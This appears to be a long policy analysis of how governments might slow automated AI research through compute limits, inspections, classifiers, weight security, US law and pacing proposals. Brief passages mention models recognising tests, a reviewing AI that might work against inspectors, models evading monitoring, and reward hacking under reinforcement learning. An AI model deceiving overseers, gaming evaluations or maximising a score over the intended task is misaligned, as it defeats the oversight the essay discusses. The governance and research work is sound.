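Whitfill and Wu studied how AI companies responded to prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more compute per employee. In the baseline model, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

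Their second model counts experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Computation became cheaper, but frontier training runs grew so quickly that each of these experiments still became more expensive relative to wages. The companies kept paying for them anyway. The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so on this model labour can hardly replace experiments.

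Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which model is right, and the data for the second are particularly weak. They had no yearly figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute. This implies that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong if it did. The one-third ratio came from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, but Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies that research compute was nine times training compute. The two sources may define research compute differently, but estimates this far apart don't reliably support either conclusion.

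The two models give different results because they make different assumptions about whether experiments must grow along with frontier AI systems. If researchers can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, a more efficient algorithm reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past and argues that this could keep progress accelerating.

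Suppose that useful experiments must be nearly as large as the frontier training run. A better algorithm then makes both more efficient in the same proportion, and a laboratory can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that the limited data rule out a software-driven intelligence explosion in this case. But they say it is unclear whether experiments must grow with the frontier run, since researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models.

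In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate relies on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise. The cleanest test would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests an easier method: asking research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

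### Do better methods produce still better ones?

A laboratory that can run enough experiments could still slow down because good ideas become harder to find. The returns to research effort, *r*, describe how far a growing workforce offsets this. When research is growing steadily, *r* is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort grows 10 percent a year and *r* is 1.5, efficiency grows 15 percent a year.

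Once AI systems do all the research, better software also adds to the workforce. If *r* is above 1, the workforce grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. If *r* equals 1, each doubling takes the same amount of time, and if *r* is below 1, each takes longer than the last.

Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of *r*, as Chan, Winter and colleagues report them, range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so *r* could easily be below 1 in two of the three. The estimates come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to researchers may have come from larger machines. If so, *r* would be lower under a cap on compute. But most estimates leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise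 *r*.

Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate from the central estimates that, without a bottleneck in compute or data, software efficiency would first double in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the previous one, so after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

In the same model, closing a hundredfold gap between a dangerous AI model and the training threshold takes between six and seven doublings. That takes about 16 months with the central estimates and two and a half years if *r* is 1. If *r* is 0.7, so each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last, it takes nearly five years. An *r* below 1 would rule out an explosion, but the threshold would still fail within a few years unless something else slowed research.

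Cunningham and colleagues ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback is already strong enough to accelerate AI progress without more people or chips. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. They take *r* to be about 1 and use past models to estimate how much algorithmic improvements raise the score. Under these estimates, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

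To estimate how close Anthropic was to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported in a survey. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the productivity benefit was close to zero. The fourfold gain therefore works out to about 9 percent per point, well below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the survey answer was probably too high.

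Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a roughly 11-fold gain. Anthropic's informal staff polls in October 2026 put the gain at about 12-fold, but they covered newer models that had presumably improved by more than 16 points, so the gain per point would be lower than this comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and say the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

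They also expect some accelerations to be short. If AI systems improve only some of the algorithms used in training, the others eventually hold back progress. Some improvements also have an upper limit. A laboratory that gets 40 percent of its chips' theoretical speed can make its computations at most two and a half times faster by using those chips better.

### A declared laboratory with a large cluster

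How much a shortage of compute holds back automated research depends heavily on who is doing the research. The table compares a cluster of 16 H100s with one of 100,000, the top of Barnett's range for training a frontier model. It assumes both clusters run at 40 percent of their theoretical speed, which is slower than the MIRI agreement assumes. The times for the large cluster are averages, because it would run many small experiments at once.

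| Computation | 16 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Published experiments behind the transformer (4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP) | Less than 2 hours | 1 second |
| Enough for about half of Barnett's innovations, one at a time (10²¹) | 2 days | 25 seconds |
| Largest run the draft agreement leaves without oversight (10²²) | 18 days | 4 minutes |
| Barnett's projected median for an innovation in 2028 (10²⁴) | 5 years | 7 hours |
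| A frontier training run (10²⁶) | About 500 years | 29 days |

For a large laboratory that inspectors know about, the objection is mostly right. Once research is fully automated, chips provide both the labour and the computing power for experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a laboratory that loses nine tenths of both inputs loses nine tenths of its research effort, whatever the elasticity. A government that controls the laboratory's chips can therefore slow its research without controlling any researchers.

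The government would have to limit all compute used for research, though, not just large training runs. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s could run about 3,500 experiments of 10²¹ FLOP every day, each below the draft agreement's lowest threshold. A rule against large runs might even speed up this research, because the laboratory could move chips from frontier training to experiments. If experiments have to match the size of the largest permitted model, capping that size while research compute keeps growing would let the laboratory run more experiments each year.

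How far a government would have to cut computing power to hold research back depends on whether progress requires frontier-scale experiments, which is disputed. With 1,000 H100s instead of 100,000, a laboratory would need about eight years for a single run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If progress depends on experiments near that size, this cut would almost stop it. But those 1,000 chips could still run a 10²¹ FLOP experiment every 42 minutes. If small experiments are enough and AI labour can choose them well, research could continue at a considerable pace, and a government that wanted to halt it would have to cut much further.

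### A covert project with a few chips

Chip controls cannot hold back a project that inspectors haven't found. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s in the world. A government that can't find the chips would have to rely on the project's need for human experts to limit it, and automation removes that need.

Having only a few chips would still limit what such a project could achieve. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million for a Llama model that performed no better. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) treats this as evidence that hardware controls cannot completely stop progress. But the same training would have taken about 20 years on sixteen of DeepSeek's chips.

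The hidden project could instead search for better algorithms. Suppose it has sixteen H100s and uses half to run about 115 digital workers, at Epoch AI's central estimate, and half for experiments. With equal weights and the baseline elasticity of 2.58, its research effort would be about 0.8 percent of that of a field with 5,000 researchers and 100,000 H100s for experiments. Five human experts with the same sixteen chips would reach only about 0.05 percent. Automation makes the project roughly 15 times as productive, but its effort is still tiny compared with the field's.

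If the field doubles software efficiency every 4.5 months, a project with 0.8 percent of the effort would take 48 years to double it once. Even if progress rises only with the square root of effort, which favours small projects, the first doubling would take about four years. A high value of *r* would help little, because progress would accelerate from such a slow start. If labour and experiments are strict complements, automation adds almost nothing, since five experts would already have more ideas than their chips could test.

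This evidence suggests that an intelligence explosion in somebody's basement is unlikely. However, the calculation assumes that research progresses smoothly, and a few important discoveries have needed little computing power. A project that found something like the transformer could pass it on to a government or company with far more chips. It could also run separate experiments at several sites, although a limit of sixteen H100s per cluster prevents large training runs. A hundred such clusters would have 1,600 H100s and cost about $50 million. Buying that many chips or building a secret data centre would be harder to hide, but a state that succeeded would face much less of a shortage.

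A small project would probably do best to improve an existing model. Anyone can download the weights of a strong open model, and one researcher Forethought interviewed said that fine-tuning, a form of post-training, uses little compute and is limited more by talent. Automated researchers could supply that talent. The draft agreement bans post-training above 10²³ FLOP, but sixteen H100s could run for six months and stay just below that limit.

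## Could governments restrict the AI systems instead of the people?

A project that replaces its experts with an AI system needs a copy of the system's weights and enough chips to run it. Governments could try to control both, and in some respects this would be easier than controlling people.

Governments could monitor AI systems more easily than a mathematician, who can work out a new algorithm on a walk, because AI systems do all their work on chips, which take up space, draw power and come from very few factories. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, but they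 could never track all the world's university graduates this way.

AI systems also leave logs, and monitoring them should meet fewer objections than monitoring people, as Scher expects. A million automated researchers would write far more code than human inspectors could read, but inspectors with some chips of their own could run enough copies of an AI model to review it and keep up.

These advantages apply only to chips that inspectors know about, and even there someone has to recognise forbidden research.

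### Inspecting the work on known chips

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is designed mainly to distinguish training from inference. Under Article VII, inspectors could limit how quickly chips exchange data, because large training runs rely more heavily on fast connections. If inspectors still couldn't be sure how the chips were being used, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors verify that they stayed off. Otherwise, companies could keep running existing models, including current versions of ChatGPT.

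Barnett accepts inference on existing models because he considers none of them catastrophically dangerous yet. He counts a model as dangerous if it could automate the research that leads to a harmful model. Once someone had trained such a model, running it could be forbidden research. Distinguishing training from inference would then no longer be enough, because a chip running an automated researcher may perform much the same calculations as a chip running a customer-service chatbot.

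Inspectors would need to know what the models were working on. Scher suggests running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on all of a model's inputs and outputs. AI companies already do this to catch other prohibited uses, so he thinks detecting AI research too would be fairly easy. Proving to outside inspectors that the classifier had seen everything would be much harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an expert assessment that detailed checks of this kind are "currently not possible without directly observing customer code or data", although methods that protect the data during a check are getting closer to being usable.

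*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses part of this problem, how to check that a data centre's owner has accurately declared all the work done there. Someone would still have to decide which work to allow and whether the declared work complied.

A classifier would also make mistakes, especially because much AI research consists of ordinary programming and statistics. Suppose models handle a billion requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000. Reviewers would receive 100,000 false alarms a day. Making the classifier less sensitive would reduce that number but let more forbidden work through. Some users would also disguise their work.

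Most of those requests come from people, so inspectors cannot monitor what a public model does without processing what its users type. Such monitoring may meet more resistance than Scher expects. He proposes limiting the intrusion by automating the checks and passing only suspicious cases to human reviewers.

Inside AI companies, an AI reviewer could read research code, experiment logs and internal documents. Scher suggests that it report only what matters for compliance, for example that a piece of code contains a new training algorithm, so that human inspectors never see the company's secrets. Programmers already use similar tools to find bugs. The inspectors would have to confirm that the review took place every time, that nobody could trick the reviewing model, and that the model itself was not working against them.

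In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) advise developers not to let AI systems assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust them. The same caution seems right for AI systems that check compliance. A model may also need to understand AI research very well to recognise an important new method, so inspectors might have to run a research-capable model to stop others from using one.

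### Reviewing training for new methods

Inspectors could also wait until someone tries to use a discovery. A covert project might find a better algorithm on a small cluster, but it would need far more chips to train a frontier model with it, and the largest data centres would almost certainly be monitored. Scher proposes that anyone training on monitored chips submit all the code beforehand. A reviewer, probably automated, would check that each method was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI.

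This check stops the project from using its discovery on the monitored chips, which would include the world's largest clusters under most plausible agreements. It works even if inspectors never find the hidden cluster, but it cannot stop the project from training on hidden chips.

The reviewer would need a workable definition of a new method. Engineers change their code constantly, and a reviewer that ignored small changes could let through much algorithmic progress. Improvements in data would be even harder to control. Scher suggests limiting how much AI-generated text developers use, which models may generate it, or which subjects it covers. Inspectors would then have to verify what data went into a model, and the existing methods for this need more research.

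Tests of finished models could serve as a backup. If an agreement had frozen both compute and methods, new models should not improve much. An unexplained gain would suggest that someone had broken the rules but would not prove it, because researchers still can't predict well how a given amount of compute and data will affect a model's abilities.

### Approving or preventing models

Governments could require monitored chips to run only models on an approved list, or let them run any model except those on a forbidden list. Scher leans towards an approved list because testers can't reliably rule out that an unfamiliar model could do AI research.

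To get a model approved, a developer might leave certain material out of its training data, try to remove the relevant skills afterwards, or train it to refuse. All of these methods currently have robustness problems. The chips would also have to provide proof of which model they were running. The closest precedent is digital rights management, which publishers use to prevent unauthorised copying of films and software, and Scher describes its record as poor.

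An approved list could also be expensive, because the models most likely to fail the test would be those best at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for.

A stricter approach would prevent developers from building models that can do AI research. In Scher's example of such a rule, code could make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data, and the finished model would have to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Inspectors would identify the training data, separate the code from the rest, and test the model.

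He offers the 5 percent figure as an illustration and doesn't claim that it would be low enough. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, it would still allow 500 billion tokens of code. The permitted amount would also grow with the training set, so a fixed limit on the number of code tokens might be safer.

A ceiling on test scores has a more basic problem, which is that a low score doesn't establish that a model's abilities are low. A test shows what a model did with certain instructions, tools and time, and the same model may do much better after further training, with better tools or with more time to compute. Scher expects testers to try fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out hidden abilities, but he says nobody can currently set an upper bound on what a model can do. Some models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes a low score even less informative.

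A training threshold avoids this difficulty because inspectors can count operations without knowing what the model will be able to do. But the threshold has to be low enough to allow for models that turn out more capable than expected. Rules on coding data and test scores could make a permitted training run less likely to produce a research-capable model, but they seem too unreliable to replace a limit on compute.

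None of these rules would remove abilities from models that already exist, including those that companies have not released.

### After someone has trained the model

If a research-capable model takes at least 10,000 chips to train but can run on eight, inspectors would have to look for installations less than a thousandth the size of those needed to train it.

Research on verification has mostly concentrated on large-scale AI activities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six kinds of check for activities that use thousands of chips over several months. According to the paper, only two of them might also work for small-scale use of a frontier model. One relies on security features built into the chips, and the other on devices that intercept the data passing between them. Either might confirm that a model's weights stay encrypted and that only monitored chips can read them,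 but developers still have to build and test much of this technology.

Destroying the model would not reliably solve the problem, because nobody could prove that every copy was gone. Inspectors can watch a factory dismantle a missile, but if they watched a developer delete a file, they still couldn't tell whether other copies existed. Training normally spreads many copies of the weights across different chips, and developers save more along the way. Barnett notes that even with tamper-proof records of the training, someone might extract the weights from the hardware, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider. He calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. A developer that really had deleted a dangerous model could therefore remain under suspicion, and he recommends monitoring the developer's inference anyway.

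The alternative is to keep the weights from spreading. Clymer, Duan and colleagues warn that thieves could use stolen AI software to build more powerful systems "without needing to build up a talented workforce of human researchers". They expect the danger to become severe if AI systems can quickly improve to catastrophic capabilities with help from only a few people with generic technical skills, though they call this speculative. They urge companies to prepare defences against the most capable attackers, which they expect to take years. Scher doubts that companies' current security could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

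Companies may also simply publish the weights. After that, thousands of people could have copies, and a government could do little to get them back. Estimates of how far such open-weight models trail closed ones vary:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capabilities since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Interconnects, a newsletter, on the Chinese model Kimi K3 | Overall performance | 3 to 5 months |
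| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months |

None of these estimates measures the ability to do AI research. If that ability spread at a similar rate, anyone could download a research-capable model roughly three to seven months after a company first offered one through its servers. The company might have used the model internally for some time before that, which would give governments longer to act if they knew about the model, but a theft could remove the delay.

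The lag applies when other developers are free to keep training, but they still need a lot of compute to catch up. At Scher's median estimate, the compute needed to match a model falls 16-fold a year. If the first research-capable model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, another developer would need about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it four months later, still 40 times the limit in the draft agreement. If every country with large data centres enforced that limit, it could keep others from training an equivalent for about 20 months after the first model was trained. Governments would have to agree on the limit before a second developer finished training, and keep the first model from leaking in the meantime.

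### What American law would allow

Most AI chips are in American data centres, so these plans depend heavily on what the US Constitution allows. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that regulating AI is possible, but that some forms of regulation would be much easier to defend in court than others.

The First Amendment's protection of speech doesn't cover hardware, and Mark and Scher think it probably doesn't cover weights either. A model's weights are instructions to a machine, and people don't discuss ideas by exchanging trillions of numbers. Algorithms are probably protected, because people write them, read them and use them to explain ideas.

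Mark and Scher base this distinction partly on a case about Snuffle, an encryption program that the researcher Bernstein wrote as an academic project. He argued that export rules kept him from teaching and publishing his work. A federal court ruled in 1996 that software could be a form of speech. In 1999 an appeals court did not extend speech protection to object code, the version of a program meant for machines. Later rulings have often upheld restrictions on what software does, even when its code also expressed ideas.

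Governments would have the most trouble with secrecy rules for research. If officials classified AI research and stopped people from publishing it, courts would probably treat this as a prior restraint (a government ban on speech before it takes place), which they presume to be unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government failed to stop the New York Times from publishing a classified study. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a ban only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

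The government won a court order in 1979 that stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The judge also had clear evidence of what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher, writing in 2025, saw no comparable demonstration for AI.

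Courts would be more likely to uphold licences for releasing models. They can accept a licensing system that affects speech if it has clear standards, quick decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and if the government must justify each refusal. Regulators might not need to prove that disaster was imminent. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving even peaceful training to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

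It is less certain that governments could legally monitor what people ask a model to do. Mark and Scher think that text people create with a language model is probably their own protected speech. A rule that blocked answers about training algorithms would restrict speech by subject, so a court might require the government to show that the rule served a compelling interest and restricted little more speech than necessary. They discuss this problem for safety tests, but it seems to apply to research classifiers too. Their analysis doesn't cover the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches and might matter when inspectors read users' requests.

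Congress would have to act first, whatever the courts thought about speech. No federal agency has clear authority to restrict the release of models or classify AI research, and since 2022 the Supreme Court has insisted on explicit authorisation for rules of major economic or political importance. A new agency could then be slow to issue rules. Two White House reviews of a significant rule can take up to 90 days each, and public comment usually adds 30 to 60 days. Together, these steps can take seven or eight months, longer than any of the estimated lags between closed and open models, and the agency would also need time to write the rule and answer comments. Congress could exempt the agency from some of these steps, and exceptions exist for emergencies and military matters.

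Much of this is untested. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or the output of language models is speech, or whether the government may make research secret from the moment someone does it. MIRI describes a closely related analysis, Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), as a starting point for further work, partly because the subject lies outside its team's expertise.

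### If some data centres stay hidden

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem for a research ban. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion about AI agreements in general. They think inspectors could still monitor known chips and track new ones even if violations needed less compute, but that searches for hidden chips would fail as the facilities got smaller.

Inspectors could start with existing data on who owns the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. But inspectors might know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house about 15 percent of the chips, though its project looked only for large sites.

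The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what an observer might notice with a rough estimate of what each facility could do. The estimate assumes that half the chips run a model that can do research, at Epoch AI's central estimate of 15 digital workers per H100, and that the other half train models at 40 percent of the chips' theoretical speed.

| H100-equivalents | What an observer might notice if nobody hides the facility | Digital workers | Time for a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
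|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 750 | 19 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 7,500 | 2 months |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant and a constant 10 megawatts of power | 75,000 | 6 days |
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 750,000 | 14 hours |

Satellites should usually find facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in a test sample and missed all four below that level. This is only one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Spies and whistleblowers might reveal some concealed facilities, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*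 (2025) rates it highly feasible to use such sources within a year.

Classifiers and lists of approved models would have no effect inside a hidden facility. They would still be worth having, because they could keep most of the world's chips from doing forbidden research, and a project with only sixteen chips would make little progress. But a project with 1,000 hidden chips and a research-capable model could have more digital workers than the leading AI companies have technical staff.

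Reviewing training runs for new methods would be more effective. A project with 1,000 H100s would still need years to train a frontier model, so it would have a strong reason to seek time on a monitored cluster. This protection would weaken if the project's discoveries reduced the compute it needed, or if it had closer to 100,000 hidden chips.

The most useful measure would be to prevent anyone from building a model that can do AI research. Without such a model, anyone running a hidden data centre would have to recruit human researchers, so whistleblowers, interviews and the threat of prison would again help governments enforce limits. Strong security around an existing model would have a similar effect, but only until someone steals or publishes the weights.

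Governments could also track every new chip from the factory to keep the hidden stock from growing. The hidden chips would gradually wear out, although better methods would let the remaining ones do more.

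## Should restraint begin before AI research is automated?

Once someone has trained a model that can do AI research, it is too late for governments to prevent it, which is a reason to act early. But acting early means accepting the drawbacks of restraint before anyone knows how large the danger is. Some people therefore propose waiting for a measurable warning, and others propose saving most of the restraint until AI systems can help make AI safe. Some critics oppose restraint at any time.

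### Which losses governments could reverse

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new AI paradigms and models that gain ability by running longer; training a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing models that can survive without human help |
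| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips or of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Cheating on chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal to accept inspections; weak deterrence |

If a government's research restrictions failed, it could still enforce them more strictly and look for the researchers it had lost track of, but it could not make anyone forget the methods discovered in the meantime. Barnett counts a model that can automate AI research as dangerous, so training one would make a difficult problem almost impossible to solve.

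All five developments in the top row are technical, and he rates none of the political obstacles worse than difficult. If he is right, a government that lacks public support for restraint today may win it later, but by then restraint may no longer be technically possible. This seems the best reason to begin restraint before the public supports it. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though, and some are debatable. For example, he calls company influence reversible, yet he expects AI companies to grow more powerful and perhaps to use their own systems to sway the public.

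### No clear point of no return

Barnett also argues that governments won't know when they are about to lose the option. Nobody can say how many untracked chips would be too many, or measure reliably whether a model could drive dangerous AI development by itself.

Anthropic's experience in autumn 2026 supports him. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages risks from its models as they improve, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation must plausibly be the cause. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic told prospective shareholders it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on her reading of METR's assessment of the company, she thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at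 METR but took no part in that assessment.

METR's best estimate, a doubling, matches the threshold exactly. But Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from a 30 percent speedup to a tripling. Anthropic also did not let METR assess how much computing power went to making models more capable and how much to making them safer. Even with months of access and a written threshold, outsiders could not establish whether the company was above or below it.

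The cause of an acceleration can be just as uncertain. METR thought automation was probably the main cause at Anthropic. OpenAI saw a steep improvement in its pretraining in 2026 but attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation.

Uncertainty alone doesn't justify early government action, because waiting can make sense if acting early has large drawbacks. Barnett responds with steps that he thinks would have only small drawbacks. Governments would find existing stockpiles of AI chips, crack down on smuggling and require that new chips work only if their location can be verified. They would encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of owning chips. They would also keep chip-making equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, fund research on monitoring, and exchange information with rivals,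 such as the locations of their large data centres. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and chip stocks.

None of these steps would slow a developer's research directly. Their costs would fall mainly on small buyers and chip makers. Early preparations could also backfire. Barnett notes that states expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips beforehand.

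Most of the steps protect a government's ability to control chips. Only the reporting requirements deal directly with automated research. A government would learn from them that a company was close to having a model that could do research, but they would not stop the company from training it. Governments would still have to decide when to limit automation itself.

### Waiting for a warning

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, would tie that decision to thresholds. It examined the three claims behind the July 2026 letter on pacing: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. It found empirical support for the first claim, though with much uncertainty, and thought the other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

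IFP does not think the current level of automation justifies limits. One reason for caution was that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's measurements showed no recent acceleration in AI capabilities, although Anthropic's measurements did show one. About three months later, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had doubled.

Under IFP's version of pacing, experts would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to other work, such as serving customers, building applications, or researching how to make AI safer and society more resilient. AI could still improve much faster than it does today, but IFP wants to avoid daily jumps like the one in hacking ability that came with Claude Mythos.

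For the measures that governments take now, IFP sets five criteria. A measure should:

- target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research proves harmless;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

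A ban on new data centres would fail the second criterion because it would also hold back medicine and ordinary business. A halt by one country alone would probably fail the fourth. The research ban in MIRI's draft agreement would have trouble meeting the first, because its broader version covers even harmless efficiency gains. Barnett's chip tracking does fairly well on all five, which suggests that the two approaches have more in common than their different tones imply.

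A practical weakness of waiting for a threshold is that governments are slow. A new American rule can take seven or eight months to pass review and public comment. On the central estimates of Chan, Winter and colleagues, software efficiency would roughly quadruple in the first eight months after full automation, provided there was no shortage of compute or data.

The thresholds, the rules and the means of enforcing them therefore have to exist beforehand. IFP wants the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs and how a company would shift its resources. IFP would give the center at least $84 million a year and has previously recommended a staff of 184. It also recommends building a data center designed from the start so outsiders can verify what happens inside.

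Chan, Winter and colleagues propose more specific tools. Companies would report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would help economists work out whether progress will be self-reinforcing. Independent evaluators might test a model before the company used it internally. If research accelerated, regulators could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, require automated research to run on networks cut off from the internet, or have data centre operators pause particular research jobs. The strictest rules would apply only to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability or exceed a set level of that ability.

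### Moving computing power out of research

Shifting a company's resources requires measuring how it uses them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each company log all its computing work, including the chip-hours each job took, and publish the share used to make AI more capable. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66 percent to 20 percent, with 51 percent then going to serving customers. They concede that basic logs would be unreliable because companies have incentives to cheat, but argue that further auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

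Such a cut reduces the computing power for research by 70 percent. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights and their baseline elasticity, research effort then falls by about 39 percent if people supply the labour. If AI systems supply it, effort falls by the full 70 percent, because they need the same chips. Automation therefore strengthens this kind of limit, while it weakens a limit on researchers.

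But a limit on the share of computing power still lets the amount grow as the company's total grows. If that total grew fivefold a year, as training compute for the largest models has, 20 percent of it would match 66 percent of the original total after about nine months. The permitted share would have to keep shrinking, or the total would need a cap too.

Companies would also argue about which work counts as capabilities work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) point out that the simplest robust definition includes everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one so that companies can keep using chips to improve safety and outsiders can keep using the models. Because companies may relabel their work, they would rather restrict some harmless research than exempt research that speeds up AI progress. For instance,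 training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some respects, but also makes it a better research assistant.

### Limiting the model instead of the effort

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another kind of limit, based partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* sets out his case. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which researchers call the loss.

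GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. A newer model began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from roughly 2.7 to 2.1 between GPT-3.5 and the newer model. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not cross it until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One such milestone might be a replacement for the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

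A perplexity limit has an advantage over a threshold on training compute, which gradually weakens as methods improve. If automated researchers found a way to train models with a tenth of the compute, the perplexity limit would still apply, and a developer would just reach it sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who, for much the same reason, considers perplexity much better than compute alone, but isn't sure it is the right measure.

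The main objection concerns reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index.

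| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to maximize a score instead of doing the intended task.

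Comparing companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Measuring per character would remove that difference, but the companies also use different test data. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, consider the idea good but weaker than other pacing proposals, partly because developers could game it. For example, a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would presumably score badly on ordinary text and so stay within the limit.

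Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI speeds up research, and outside auditors working inside companies. He would also have developers wait before using a new model to help build its successor. All of these checks depend on developers letting others see their models, so they would do little about a hidden laboratory.

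### Waiting until AI systems can do safety research

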